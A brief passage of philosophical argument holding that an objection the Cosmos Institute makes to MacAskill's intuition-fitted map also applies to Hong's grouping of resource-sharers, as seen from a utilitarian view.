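Cosmos Institute objects that MacAskill's map isn't based on independent facts, since he designed it to fit moral intuitions. The same objection applies to Hong's groups, because Hong accepts that we can't decide which groups matter without asking which ways of sharing resources seem better. People who already believe that humans deserve a share will probably count humanity as a group, but a utilitarian who sees only individuals with different amounts of welfare has been given little reason to do the same.
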